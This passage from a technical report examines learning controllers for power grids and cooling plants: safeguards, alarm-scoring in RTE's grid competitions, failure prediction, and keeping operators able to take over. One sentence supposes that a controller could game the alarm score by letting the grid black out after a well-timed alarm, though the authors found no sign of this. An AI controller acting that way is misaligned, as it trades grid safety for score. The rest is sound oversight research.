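The best-known industrial example is the cooling of Google's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that had moved from advising operators to controlling the equipment directly. The operators had asked for this because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and chose the best one within the safety limits.

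The system had eight safeguards, which cover most of the structure described above:

- Before an action, the software discarded options in which it had low confidence. The cloud system then checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked it again against its own.
- During operation, the system monitored the safety limits continuously and kept the cloud software in constant communication with the plant.
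- If the AI broke a limit, control moved automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules stood ready as a backup, and operators could leave AI control at any time.

Gamble and Gao reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent compared with historical performance, after only months of operation. They had deliberately kept the system within a narrow range, accepting smaller savings. They did not report how often the safeguards stepped in, so their account is better evidence of how the system was designed than of how safely it ran. A cooling plant also allows more time to correct a mistake than a grid does, because a building warms up slowly, while an overloaded line can trip within minutes.

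DeepMind and Google later tested a similar algorithm with Trane, a maker of building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports three-month trials at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. Control alternated daily between the RL controller and Trane's conventional rules, and the RL controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. This comparison is fairer than the one from 2018 because the team had tuned the conventional rules beforehand and compared hours with similar weather and load.

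The trials also ran into several problems that a grid operator should expect. The team left out the first two hours of data after each handoff because the previous controller's effects lingered. Temperature sensors drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. The controller had to meet 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, and sometimes the limits on actions left it with no permitted action. Some limits on readings were so tight that the conventional rules also failed to meet them, and the engineers had to revise those limits with Trane.

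*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes these trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of RL, because it found no public primary source showing that the controller used RL rather than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, however, say their core RL algorithm is similar to the one in the data centres. Whether or not it used RL, the system that Gamble and Gao describe faced the same handoff problem, because a learned model chose the actions and conventional rules had to be ready to replace it.

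## Choosing when the controller should call the operator

When neither the learning controller nor its fallback can handle a problem, a person has to step in. In the earlier example, a full response by an operator takes 42 minutes, so a call 10 minutes before a blackout would come too late. A controller that called at every sign of trouble would rarely be late, but operators would soon stop taking its calls seriously.

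The designer therefore has to decide how likely a failure must be before the controller calls. If F is the cost of an unnecessary call and M the cost of a missed one, a call is worthwhile when

chance of failure > F / (F + M)

A grid operator that considers a missed call 19 times as bad as an unnecessary one should have the controller call when the chance of failure exceeds 1 in 20. That chance is much harder to estimate than the threshold, because it depends on what the controller will do next as well as on the state of the grid.

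### The 2021 competition

The main worked example is from 2021, when one round of RTE's Learning to Run a Power Network series scored controllers on whether they called for help in time. Marot (2022), the RTE researcher who led the work, explained in a presentation that earlier rounds had produced better controllers, but none close to running a grid alone. The aim therefore became an assistant that could communicate with operators and give them control.

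Under the rules described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021), each controller ran part of a 118-node test grid through 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. About once a day, a program called the opponent disconnected a line for two to eight hours, choosing heavily loaded lines more often. Lines that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes tripped, and the week ended in a blackout if any consumer lost supply. At any step, the controller could send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid.

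An attention budget represented the operator by limiting how often the controller could call. Each alarm reduced the budget by 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day, up to a maximum of 3. A controller with a full budget could send three alarms in a row, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another. With 1.5 left, it could send one alarm and then had to wait eight hours for the next.

The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before the blackout, with a margin of 25 minutes either way. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an alarm in the last 10 minutes leaves no time for a study, and that one more than an hour ahead is too unselective. Each week earned an alarm score:

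- 100 points if the grid survived, however many alarms the controller had sent
- up to 100 points if the grid blacked out after a valid alarm
- minus 200 points if it blacked out without one

The final score gave the alarm score a weight of 0.3 and operating cost a weight of 0.7, so a perfectly timed alarm could add 0.3 × 300 = 90 points to the score of a failed week. A struggling controller might therefore gain by letting the grid black out at the right moment after an alarm. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the leading entries and found no sign of it.

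### Which scoring formula holds

For a valid alarm sent t minutes before the blackout, the paper prints a linear formula:

100 × (1 − |35 − t| / 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. But the paper's own results fit a squared version:

100 × (1 − ((35 − t) / 25)²) × area factor

Nine alarms in the published results were valid. One came exactly 35 minutes ahead, named the right area and scored 100, which fits both formulas. The other eight received the lower area factor:

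| Minutes before blackout | Linear formula | Squared formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, which rewards controllers for good alarms during training, also squares the timing error. The official score came from a separate routine, so the squared formula's match with all nine published scores is stronger evidence. The squared formula is the better choice, although Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) kept the linear one in the journal version. Neither formula exactly reproduces the leaderboard's average alarm scores, so the published details may come from a slightly different run.

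The squared formula deducts little for small timing errors, but the score drops abruptly at the edges of the timing range. An alarm in the right area scores 36 points if it comes 15 minutes ahead. At exactly 10 minutes the timing score is zero, and RTE's code then treats the alarm as if the controller had never sent it, so the week scores minus 200.

Both formulas also treat early and late alarms alike. Under the squared formula, alarms 20 and 50 minutes ahead each earn 64 points in the right area, but only the 50-minute alarm gives an operator the 42 minutes that a full response takes. A grid operator that adapts this score should penalise late alarms more than early ones.

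### What the best controllers achieved

| | Winner (Xd_silly) | Runner-up (SupremaciaChina) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived, of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget to call | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |

Each controller failed only eight times, which is too few to show which was better at predicting its own failures. An alarm preceded every failure, and the seven invalid alarms were wrong only in their timing. Six came exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line, and the seventh came 75 minutes before.

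Some of the good timing was luck. In two of the weeks when both controllers failed, their last alarms came close to the ideal moment, but Marot and colleagues think both would probably have sent another alarm if their budget had allowed it. The controllers were worse at naming the right area, and only one of the nine valid alarms earned full credit for it.

The number of alarms per useful warning matters more to a control room. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and five of its failures had a valid alarm. The runner-up sent about 105, and four of its failures had a valid alarm. If an operator had spent 35 minutes on each of the winner's alarms, the work would have averaged a manageable 22 minutes a day. But no blackout would have followed about 15 of every 16 alarms. Some of those alarms were probably still justified, because the controller was in real difficulty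 and then recovered.

The winning controller used a neural network to predict how actions would affect line loading, searched for sequences of up to four actions, and simulated the best ones. It sent an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. The runner-up combined rules that reacted to any overload with a learned model that estimated how appropriate an alarm would be, with a threshold of 70 per cent. As a result, it used up its alarm budget faster, and for a tenth of the time it could not have sent an alarm.

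A real control room could not accept a call budget that blocks warnings of an imminent blackout, so the budget should limit only routine calls. A controller that has used up its budget could still list less urgent concerns for the operator to read at a quiet moment.

### Why simple rules suit a controller that does nothing

Marot and colleagues also tested how well simple alarm rules worked. Their first rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. They tried it in 24 scenarios, each a month long, with two controllers: one that never acted and one that simulated many actions and chose the best. Neither controller completed any scenario, so there were 24 failures to predict for each.

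| Alarm rule | Controller that does nothing | Controller that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Line out and another overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Same, plus simulated loss of further lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With the passive controller, an overload on a grid that has already lost a line nearly always ends in a blackout, so the first rule only has to detect the overload. The active controller often fixes the overload, which makes the alarm unnecessary and wastes budget. It then fails later, for more complicated reasons that the rule does not cover. The second rule also simulated losing each line that the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if this caused a serious overload. This helped greatly with the passive controller but only a little with the active one.

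Later data support this explanation. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, ran each of three controllers 10 times through 1,662 simulated weeks on a 118-node grid and collected nearly 40,000 failures. A controller that did nothing failed in 99 per cent of the runs, and two that used topology actions failed in about 70 per cent. Lehna and colleagues then grouped the failures by the state of the grid just before each one. A group with many disconnected lines contained 56 per cent of the passive controller's failures but only 12 per cent of the active controllers' failures. About 60 per cent of the active controllers' failures belonged to a group with many rearranged substations.

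An alarm rule has to fit the controller it is used with. If engineers retrain the controller so that it handles overloads better, the old rule will raise more unnecessary alarms and may miss the controller's new kinds of failure.

### Alerts about particular lines

The 2021 rules were close to impossible to meet because the opponent attacked at random, and no controller could know 35 minutes ahead that a blackout would follow an attack that had not yet happened. In RTE's next competition with a warning score, in 2023, controllers instead had to judge whether they would cope if a particular line were lost at that moment, which they could do with the information they had.

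| | Alarm (2021) | Alert (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | One of three areas | A particular line |
| When it must come | 10 to 60 minutes before the blackout | Before the line is lost |
| What discourages too many | An attention budget | A penalty if the line is lost and the grid survives |
| Weight in the final score | 30% | 25% |

RTE (2023) gave the remaining weight to operating cost (60 per cent) and the use of renewable energy (15 per cent). RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* shows how a controller could learn to send alerts. After the opponent disconnects a line, the code waits up to an hour to see whether the grid blacks out, and then gives a reward:

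| | Grid survives the hour | Grid blacks out |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on that line | −1 | +2 |
| No alert | +1 | −10 |

An unnecessary alert scores 2 points lower than silence, and a missed alert scores 12 points lower than a correct one. A controller trained on these values should therefore send an alert if its chance of failing after the loss of the line is more than 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14 per cent.

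This resembles the N-1 rule, which operators already know, and gives them something definite to prepare for. But the code scores an alert only if its line is lost. A controller can keep alerts on a dozen other lines for days without penalty, and an operator would have to look at all of them. The code also sets no minimum notice, because it checks only whether the alert was active in the step when the line went out.

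An example controller from RTE (2023) deals with the first problem by limiting alerts to the worst 30 per cent of the lines that the opponent can attack. It simulates the loss of each attackable line and ranks the lines by the number of overloads that follow. But it simulates only one step ahead and leaves out the controller's response to the overloads, so its alerts have the same weakness as the 2021 rules.

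*Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a paper by Artelys, whose controller topped the competition's final leaderboard, reports alert scores of 61.13, 48.97 and 46.55 for the best three entries. The second-placed controller would have won without the alert score, because it had slightly lower operating costs than the winner and used much more of the available renewable energy. These figures cannot be compared with those from 2021 because the grid and the scoring had changed.

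The AI4REALNET project's 2026 competition dropped warnings from the score. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives the score's weights as 0.8 for operating cost and 0.2 for low-carbon energy. The paper's controller, which uses optimisation and simulation without a learned policy, completed 189 of 208 test scenarios (91 per cent). The 2021 winner completed 67 per cent on a different grid. The score does not measure whether the 2026 controller could have warned an operator of its 19 failures. The controller simulates only the next 10 minutes when choosing an action, which would be too short a horizon for a useful call. AI4REALNET still lists an "alarm function" as part of its AI assistant in a presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026).

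### Learning to predict failure

Engineers can train a separate model on past failures instead of writing an alarm rule. Lehna and colleagues took the state of the grid 25, 15 and 5 minutes before each failure in their collection, added an equal number of heavily loaded states that were not soon followed by failure, and trained five types of model to tell the two groups apart. The best was LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. It classified 87 per cent of cases correctly, including on a separate set of scenarios from RTE.

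LightGBM was weakest 25 minutes before a failure, when a control room most needs a warning, and classified 38 per cent of those states as safe. More than half of its 30 most informative inputs measured how long a particular line had already been overloaded. Those inputs are useful shortly before a failure, but an operator can see an overloaded line without a learned model. The type of controller in charge was also among the 30, which again shows that failure depends on the controller as well as the grid.

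The 87 per cent also comes from data in which half the states precede a failure. On a real grid, failures are rare. Suppose a control room sees 20 heavily loaded but safe states a day and one failure every 100 days, and the model wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe states. It would send two false alarms a day, more than the 1.5 a day that the 2021 budget could sustain. Over 100 days, the operators would get 200 false alarms and a 62 per cent chance of a warning 25 minutes before the one real failure. A higher threshold would mean fewer false alarms but more missed failures.

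Some failures cannot be predicted early enough from the current state of the grid. About a tenth of the failures that Lehna and colleagues collected followed an attack on one particular line, and the grid always collapsed less than 15 minutes after that attack. The grid may show nothing unusual beforehand. An alert of the 2023 type could identify this line in advance, so that operators can prepare a plan or change the grid.

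### Limiting the share of missed calls

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit. Zhang's design, which switches to a fallback without involving a person, sets its threshold in a similar way. An example from robotics is closer to the problem of calling an operator. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that can stop a robot or ask a person to take over. For a limit of 5 per cent, it works like this:

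1. People watch the robot and mark the states in which something has gone wrong. Suppose they collect 99.
2. For each of these error states, the software measures the distance to the most similar other one.
3. It sorts the 99 distances and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In operation, it sends a warning whenever the current state is within that distance of any recorded error.

If new errors resemble the recorded ones, the system will miss at most 5 per cent of them on average. A 5 per cent limit requires at least 19 recorded errors, and a stricter limit of 1 per cent requires at least 99. The 2026 controller's 19 failures would therefore be just enough for a 5 per cent limit, if they were independent of each other. Better controllers fail less often, which leaves less data for predicting the remaining failures.

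As in Zhang's design, the limit does not cover false alarms. A stricter limit requires a larger distance, so more ordinary states fall within it and trigger warnings. The method also counts a warning as successful if it comes at the moment of the error. That may be soon enough for a drone that can switch to hovering, but it is too late to help a control room. Grid engineers would have to label the states 35 to 60 minutes before each failure as errors. Those states look much more like normal operation, so false alarms would increase.

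Conformal methods can also give an operator a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. For example, the screen might show both "survives" and "fails within 25 minutes", with a guarantee that such sets contain the true outcome 95 per cent of the time. This does not tell the operator whether to begin a study. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that it remains unclear how much these sets help people make decisions, because the guarantee has no simple relation to the person's goals. A well-calibrated probability would be easier to use, since the operator could compare a 12 per cent chance of failure with a 5 per cent threshold.

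Control room tools still lag behind this research. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) describes a planned use in which AI prompts the operator to intervene and shows each recommendation's predicted effect and the AI's confidence in the recommendation. For TenneT's GridOptions, Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest alerts, for example when the tool recommends an action for the first time. The tool could trigger that alert from a record of past recommendations, without calculating a probability.

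### Attention as a number

No operator took part in the 2021 test. An alarm reduced the budget and could change the score, but the same controller kept running the grid until the blackout. The results show how often controllers could foresee their failures, but not whether a person with 35 minutes' notice would have prevented any of them. The designers chose the 35 minutes themselves and expected that later competitions might adjust it.

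The budget is also simpler than the theory of trust behind it. Marot and colleagues expect a relevant warning to strengthen the operator's trust and an irrelevant one to weaken it, but their budget falls by 1 in either case and recovers at the same rate afterwards. It also doesn't account for workload. An operator has much less attention to spare during a storm than on a quiet night, and that is also when the controller is more likely to call. In the competition, too, the two leading controllers often sent alarms while the opponent was attacking.

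Marot and colleagues' evidence about people is indirect. They cite an MIT study that found advanced AI agents can be frustrating teammates in the card game Hanabi. This is a reason to test a controller with the people who will use it, but it does not help in choosing between one call a day and three. Artelys thinks the interface between the controller and the operator is probably the most important work left, and is developing a decision-support tool with TenneT and its operators.

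A trial could put real operators at the desk and reuse the simulated weeks from the competitions. Some shifts would get calls at a threshold of 1 in 20 and others at 1 in 5. The researchers would record how long operators take to find each problem, how many calls they dismiss without a study, and how many blackouts they prevent. They should also vary how busy the shifts are, because an operator who can handle three calls on a quiet night may have time for only one during a storm.

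## Keeping operators able to take over

A call 35 minutes before a blackout helps only if the person who answers it can still run that part of the grid. NERC's position is that the operator has the final say, but operators with full authority to override a controller may be unable to do so because their skills have faded, they have lost track of the grid's condition, or they routinely approve whatever appears on the screen.

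### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of this problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates learning controllers by decades. Writing about industrial process control, Bainbridge argued that automation can leave operators with fewer but harder tasks. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance and leave the operator the rest, mainly the rare and difficult ones. On a grid, the controller would handle everyday overloads, and the operator would handle a storm that takes out three lines at once.

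The everyday work also gave operators practice for emergencies such as storms. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Operators also forget how the plant behaves, since people recall best what they use often. The first people to supervise an automated plant may cope well because they once ran it manually, but their successors won't have that experience.

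Shift work makes practice even rarer. If a controller hands over a serious problem four times a year and six teams share the shifts, each team meets one about once every 18 months. If engineers halve the number of these problems, the interval grows to three years. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Even a well-practised operator needs to know what the grid is doing now. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. The 42-minute response in the earlier example included four minutes for understanding the problem. If that took 15 to 30 minutes instead, the response would take 53 to 68 minutes, although some of that time may overlap with the study.

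Watching the controller does not keep an operator ready to take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators also cannot check every decision when a computer makes them faster and bases them on more factors than a person can.

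Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. A voltage controller might keep raising the reactive output of nearby generators to support a weak district. The operator sees normal voltages until the generators reach their limits, and then takes over a grid with no reserve left. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to monitor for unusual changes and to fail obviously.

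The paper reports no experiment of its own, and the studies it describes come mostly from process plants and aviation. Its argument applies to grids to the extent that a controller takes over the operators' daily work, and an advisory tool does this only in part.

### Awareness, bias and habit

Situational awareness is an accurate picture of what is happening and what will happen next. Researchers commonly divide it into three levels. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, a presentation from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, gives questions that a trainer can ask during a simulation to test each level:

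- Perception: what has changed, and what were the key events?
- Comprehension: what state is the grid in, and which problems need attention first?
- Projection: how will the arming levels of a remedial action scheme change as the day goes on?

An operator supervising a learning controller might be able to answer the first two questions from the screen but not the third, because the grid's future depends partly on what the controller will do.

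Automation bias, or relying too much on software, can lead an operator to carry out a bad proposal or overlook a problem that the software has not reported. In 2003, for example, a FirstEnergy operator took the absence of alarms as proof that nothing was wrong.

Approval by habit means confirming proposals without examining them. It happens partly because operators lack time and partly because bad proposals are rare. Suppose a controller makes ten proposals a shift and one in 200 is harmful. An operator who studies each proposal for 35 minutes would find a harmful one once every 20 shifts, after about 117 hours of checking. Most people would soon start to skip checks. The log would not show this, because it records the same approval either way, but the time between proposal and approval is a better indicator. If operators regularly approve complex plans within 20 seconds, they are probably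 not studying them.

### What studies of grid operators have found

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The respondents saw automation as essential on a more volatile grid that needs more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, partly because earlier projects had left them with too many tools and outdated systems. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, and the questionnaire measured attitudes rather than the ability to take over.

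Svensson's thesis *Being in Control* (2025), which includes interviews with experts from power production and transmission, describes a reversal that fits Bainbridge's argument. Volatility has recently moved operators from monitoring towards action, but automation is likely to make their work more passive again. For example, software is taking over the activation of a type of balancing reserve that Nordic operators activated mainly by telephone, and each call gave them a little practice in balancing the grid.

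The most detailed performance data come from a single person. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early prototype called ACAT in PNNL's replica of a control room. ACAT uses a neural network to recommend actions when the loss of a component would push the grid past its limits. After a training session, the participant solved seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node grid, both with ACAT and with only the written procedures. The table shows the first attempt without ACAT and the attempt with it. The published times have no unit but appear to be in seconds.

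| Scenario | Difficulty | Without ACAT | With ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| High voltage in the north | Easy | 591 | 0 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | 462 | 103 |
| Overloads after the loss of a large line | Easy | 417 | 630 |
| Overload after the loss of a transformer | Medium | 468 | 918 |
| Risk of voltage collapse after a line loss | Medium | 605 | 721 |
| Voltage collapse after a transformer loss | Medium | 289 | 148 |
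| Possible blackout | Hard | 560 | 746 |

The zero is a case that the participant solved at once from memory. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that the participant was generally slower with ACAT, but the evidence is weak. Excluding the remembered case, the average time is 544 with ACAT and 467 without it, and they found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on completion time.

The results on trust are clearer. In five of the seven scenarios, the participant rated ACAT about a point lower than the written procedures on a five-point scale, and often ignored its advice, with good reason. ACAT identified locations by number, while operators know substations by name. It recommended cutting off customers too often, although the participant never needed to, and did not suggest common remedies such as switching lines or starting idle plants. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study with a similar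 result, in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

In one scenario with ACAT available, a participant found a plan that removed every violation in the study simulator, but then skipped one step, switching a reactor, on the console that represented the real grid. The participant was confident that the other steps would be enough, but violations remained. Software could catch this kind of mistake by comparing the operator's commands with the tested plan.

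The trial shows that the opposite of automation bias is also a practical risk. An operator who ignores poor advice for good reasons may keep ignoring the advice after engineers have improved it. But the trial involved only one person using a prototype on an unfamiliar grid, so it cannot show how operators in general would behave.

### Showing several options

TenneT's GridOptions tool gives operators evidence for and against several plans, with the aim of keeping them from trusting it too much or too little. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, tested it with all eight senior operators who used it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. All eight finished, four of them without any difficulty. The average score was 90 out of 100 for task success and 69 for trust.

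Three of the eight then did longer tasks and gave the tool 92 out of 100 for usability and zero for workload. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent earlier results, and the workload score suggests that the tasks were easy. More importantly, the test included no cases where the tool's plans were poor. The test therefore shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice its mistakes. Viebahn and colleagues list this and more stressful situations as subjects for further tests.

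They also observed that operators sometimes skipped the last steps, in which they open a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions, because they already knew the actions. This saves time when the plans are correct, but an operator with this habit could miss an unfamiliar switching action in a plan.

Showing operators several options may help them judge a plan without preserving their ability to make one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues point out that operators came up with remedies entirely by themselves before GridOptions. Bainbridge warns that people who follow advice get no practice in working things out, and may learn little from information that takes no effort to absorb. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that a tool that reflects the operator's own decision-making style could support learning and motivation, but it might also reinforce the operator's mistakes. A simpler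 measure would be for operators to sketch their own remedy once or twice a week before the screen shows the tool's plans. Comparing the two would give them practice and feedback, and would sometimes reveal an option that the software had missed.

### Different deadlines, different ways of working

The time available determines how much of the planning an operator can do. For *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. As real time approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but the pressure to act increases, so the researchers designed a separate way of working for each period.

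| Period | What the operator does | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | Limits the search, for example to one region and under five minutes | Finds remedies quickly | One plan to carry out now |
| Intraday | Fixes one substation's layout, asks for a second change, weighs cost against risk | Recalculates and warns when the plan stops working | A series of steps to take as needed |
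| Day ahead | Compares different weather forecasts and looks for a common remedy | Tests a plan made for one forecast against another | Plans for several possible days |

Suppose two forecasts for tomorrow show congestion in different places. The operator asks the software for remedies for each, has it test each remedy against the other forecast, and finds one that helps in both cases. With a day left, the operator can wait and see how the forecast develops. If a line fails the next afternoon, the operator already knows the weak points and the possible remedies. Bainbridge's manual operators built up this kind of knowledge before their shifts, and a controller that worked out everything overnight would not provide it.

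In real time, the operator has little opportunity to learn and mainly narrows the search. The design therefore depends on the earlier planning, and an operator who starts a shift just before a failure would need a good briefing from the outgoing operator. The design is still only a proposal, and Koster and colleagues have not measured whether operators who work this way notice bad plans more often or take over faster.

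### Simulator training

A simulator can give operators practice on the hard cases that automation has made rare. PNNL has trained operators from four utilities in exercises where a trainer rated their situational awareness from 1 to 5. Fallon reports that situational awareness alone did not capture how the operators thought, because they moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning what to do. A readiness test should therefore cover what operators do as well as how they answer questions.

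PNNL's next course, with 12 hours of training in critical thinking, will also record which displays operators open after an event and compare these with the best sequence. The first measure is

content accuracy = correct steps / (correct steps + unnecessary steps + missing steps)

If the best response uses five displays and an operator opens four of them plus two others, the score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 1), or 57 per cent. The second measure is the share of the correct steps that the operator took in the right order. If three of the four were in order, it is 75 per cent. The same recordings could show whether an operator looks at independent measurements before approving a controller's proposal, which would help detect automation bias.

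PNNL has also designed AI training for people without a technical background. In one exercise, trainees sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn where it tends to go wrong. Utilities have an incentive to take part in PNNL's operator training because it can count towards NERC certification. Fallon does not yet report whether either course makes operators better at taking over.

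However realistic a simulator is, nobody can program it with a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies and using events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. Bainbridge adds that it makes little sense to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that few procedures or automated systems would function without variation in how people work. In a drill, an operator who solves the problem in an unexpected way should get credit if the grid stays secure.

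For a learning controller, good drills would include faults in the controller and its data. A trainer could freeze one meter reading, stop the controller halfway through splitting a substation, or present a plan that fails if the wind forecast is wrong. Most of the proposals in a drill should still be sound, or trainees will learn to reject them. Planting false proposals in live operation would be worse, because operators would stop trusting the controller. Bainbridge warns that artificial failures in general have this effect.

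### Manual periods and staffing

Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Half an hour in a 12-hour shift is about 4 per cent of the time. If a controller cuts transmission losses by 3.6 per cent, as in the Zhangjiagang simulations, switching it off for that long would reduce the saving to about 3.45 per cent. The operator might first have to lower the flows on some lines, which would add to the cost.

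Such periods would also test the handoff itself, including the displays, the phone lines and the list of unfinished commands. But Bainbridge only offered the idea for discussion, and no grid study described here has tested it. A quiet half-hour gives practice in routine switching but not in handling a storm, so manual periods can supplement simulator training but not replace it. Operators may still welcome manual periods. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

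Practice is of little use to an operator who has no time to check proposals. Suppose routine work takes up 70 per cent of a 12-hour shift on a normal day and 90 per cent during a storm. That leaves time for six 35-minute studies on the normal day but only two during the storm. Limiting calls with an attention budget does not create time for the necessary ones. A grid operator should therefore plan its staffing for difficult days, for example by keeping a second person on call solely to check proposals.

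Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by Sinaiko, who found that people let a computer assign most tasks when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. If grid operators behave the same way, they will tend to take over from a controller when they have the least time to do its work. But Viebahn and colleagues expect people with a low workload to check the AI more, at least during a test, so the effect may depend on the situation.

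### When the grid is too fast or complex to run by hand

Even if practice preserves operators' skills, those skills may no longer be enough. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) reports that TenneT's operators already work with narrower margins and have less time to find the best remedy, so they sometimes have to accept a worse one. Even a well-trained operator cannot search 10¹⁵ substation layouts or stop a cascade that lasts 24 seconds.

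Bainbridge agrees that if a failure develops within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. She adds that nobody should build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and a failure would be unacceptable.

Bainbridge describes experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people performed better with manual control when managing a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they no longer had to steer. On grids too, automating the fast work can probably free operators to plan, but not always. The timings from aviation do not apply to grids, because a pilot controls one aircraft from moment to moment, while a control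 room operator works over minutes or hours and through many other people.

The objection is therefore right about one skill, finding the cheapest layout. Operators do not need to match a learning controller at this, and training them to do so would waste time. They need to recognise when the controller or its data are wrong, bring the grid to a state that simpler methods can hold, and keep it there until help arrives. At the Jim Bridger plant, for example, staff only have to reduce output to 1,300 megawatts, not reproduce the lost scheme's calculations.

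A control room can test whether its teams can still take over. In a simulator, the controller could fail during the evening peak, leaving the team 30 minutes to secure the grid with redispatch and prepared plans. If trained teams need 50 minutes, the company has to make up the 20-minute gap with earlier warnings, more margin or a better fallback. If they cannot secure the grid at all, the company should stop counting manual takeover as a safeguard.

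## Testing the controller before it touches the real grid

Nearly all the evidence about learning controllers comes from simulators, so its reliability depends on how accurately they model the grid. Engineers call the difference between a controller's simulated and real-world performance the simulation-to-reality gap. Tests can reveal part of this gap before the controller has any authority over the grid. The rest appears only in operation, so the controller's first live actions should be ones where an unexpected result would do little harm.

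### What simulators leave out

Most simulators for RL work in steps of several minutes and calculate the state the grid settles into after each action. They skip the seconds before the grid settles, when voltage can collapse or generators can fall out of sync.

Simulators also usually give the controller exact readings, all taken at the same moment. Mouco (2024), in *Real-Time Dynamic Security Assessment of Bulk Power Exchange Using PMUs*, reports on data from ONS, Brazil's national grid operator. ONS was operating 600 phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second, and about 80 per cent of the data were good. If a controller needed ten such readings at once, and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being good, all ten would be good only about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Delay causes errors too. If the flow on a line is rising by 3 megawatts a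 minute, a five-minute-old reading is 15 megawatts too low.

Many simulators merge points in a substation into one node when closed breakers connect them. In the New England study of voltage control, this reduced about 21,000 points to 1,200 nodes. The merged model cannot show whether a breaker sticks or whether a substation can physically form the layout a controller requests. *RL2Grid* points out that operators cannot connect every line to every busbar.

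Protection is also more complicated on a real grid. Grid2Op trips a line after a set time of overload, but real relays can act for reasons nobody expected. In replies to comments on its draft report on Brazil's 2023 blackout, ONS (2023) describes four hydropower units that tripped when the frequency in their isolated area rose above 70 hertz, on a 60-hertz grid. The relay function that tripped them was meant to protect a generator at standstill, but these were running normally. Elsewhere, low voltage blocked relays that should have cut load.

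Simulators often end at the company's border and replace the neighbouring grids with fixed or recorded flows. A controller may then learn to send power across the border because nothing there responds. On the real grid, a neighbour may have an automatic protection scheme that disconnects lines, like the one that cut off San Diego in 2011.

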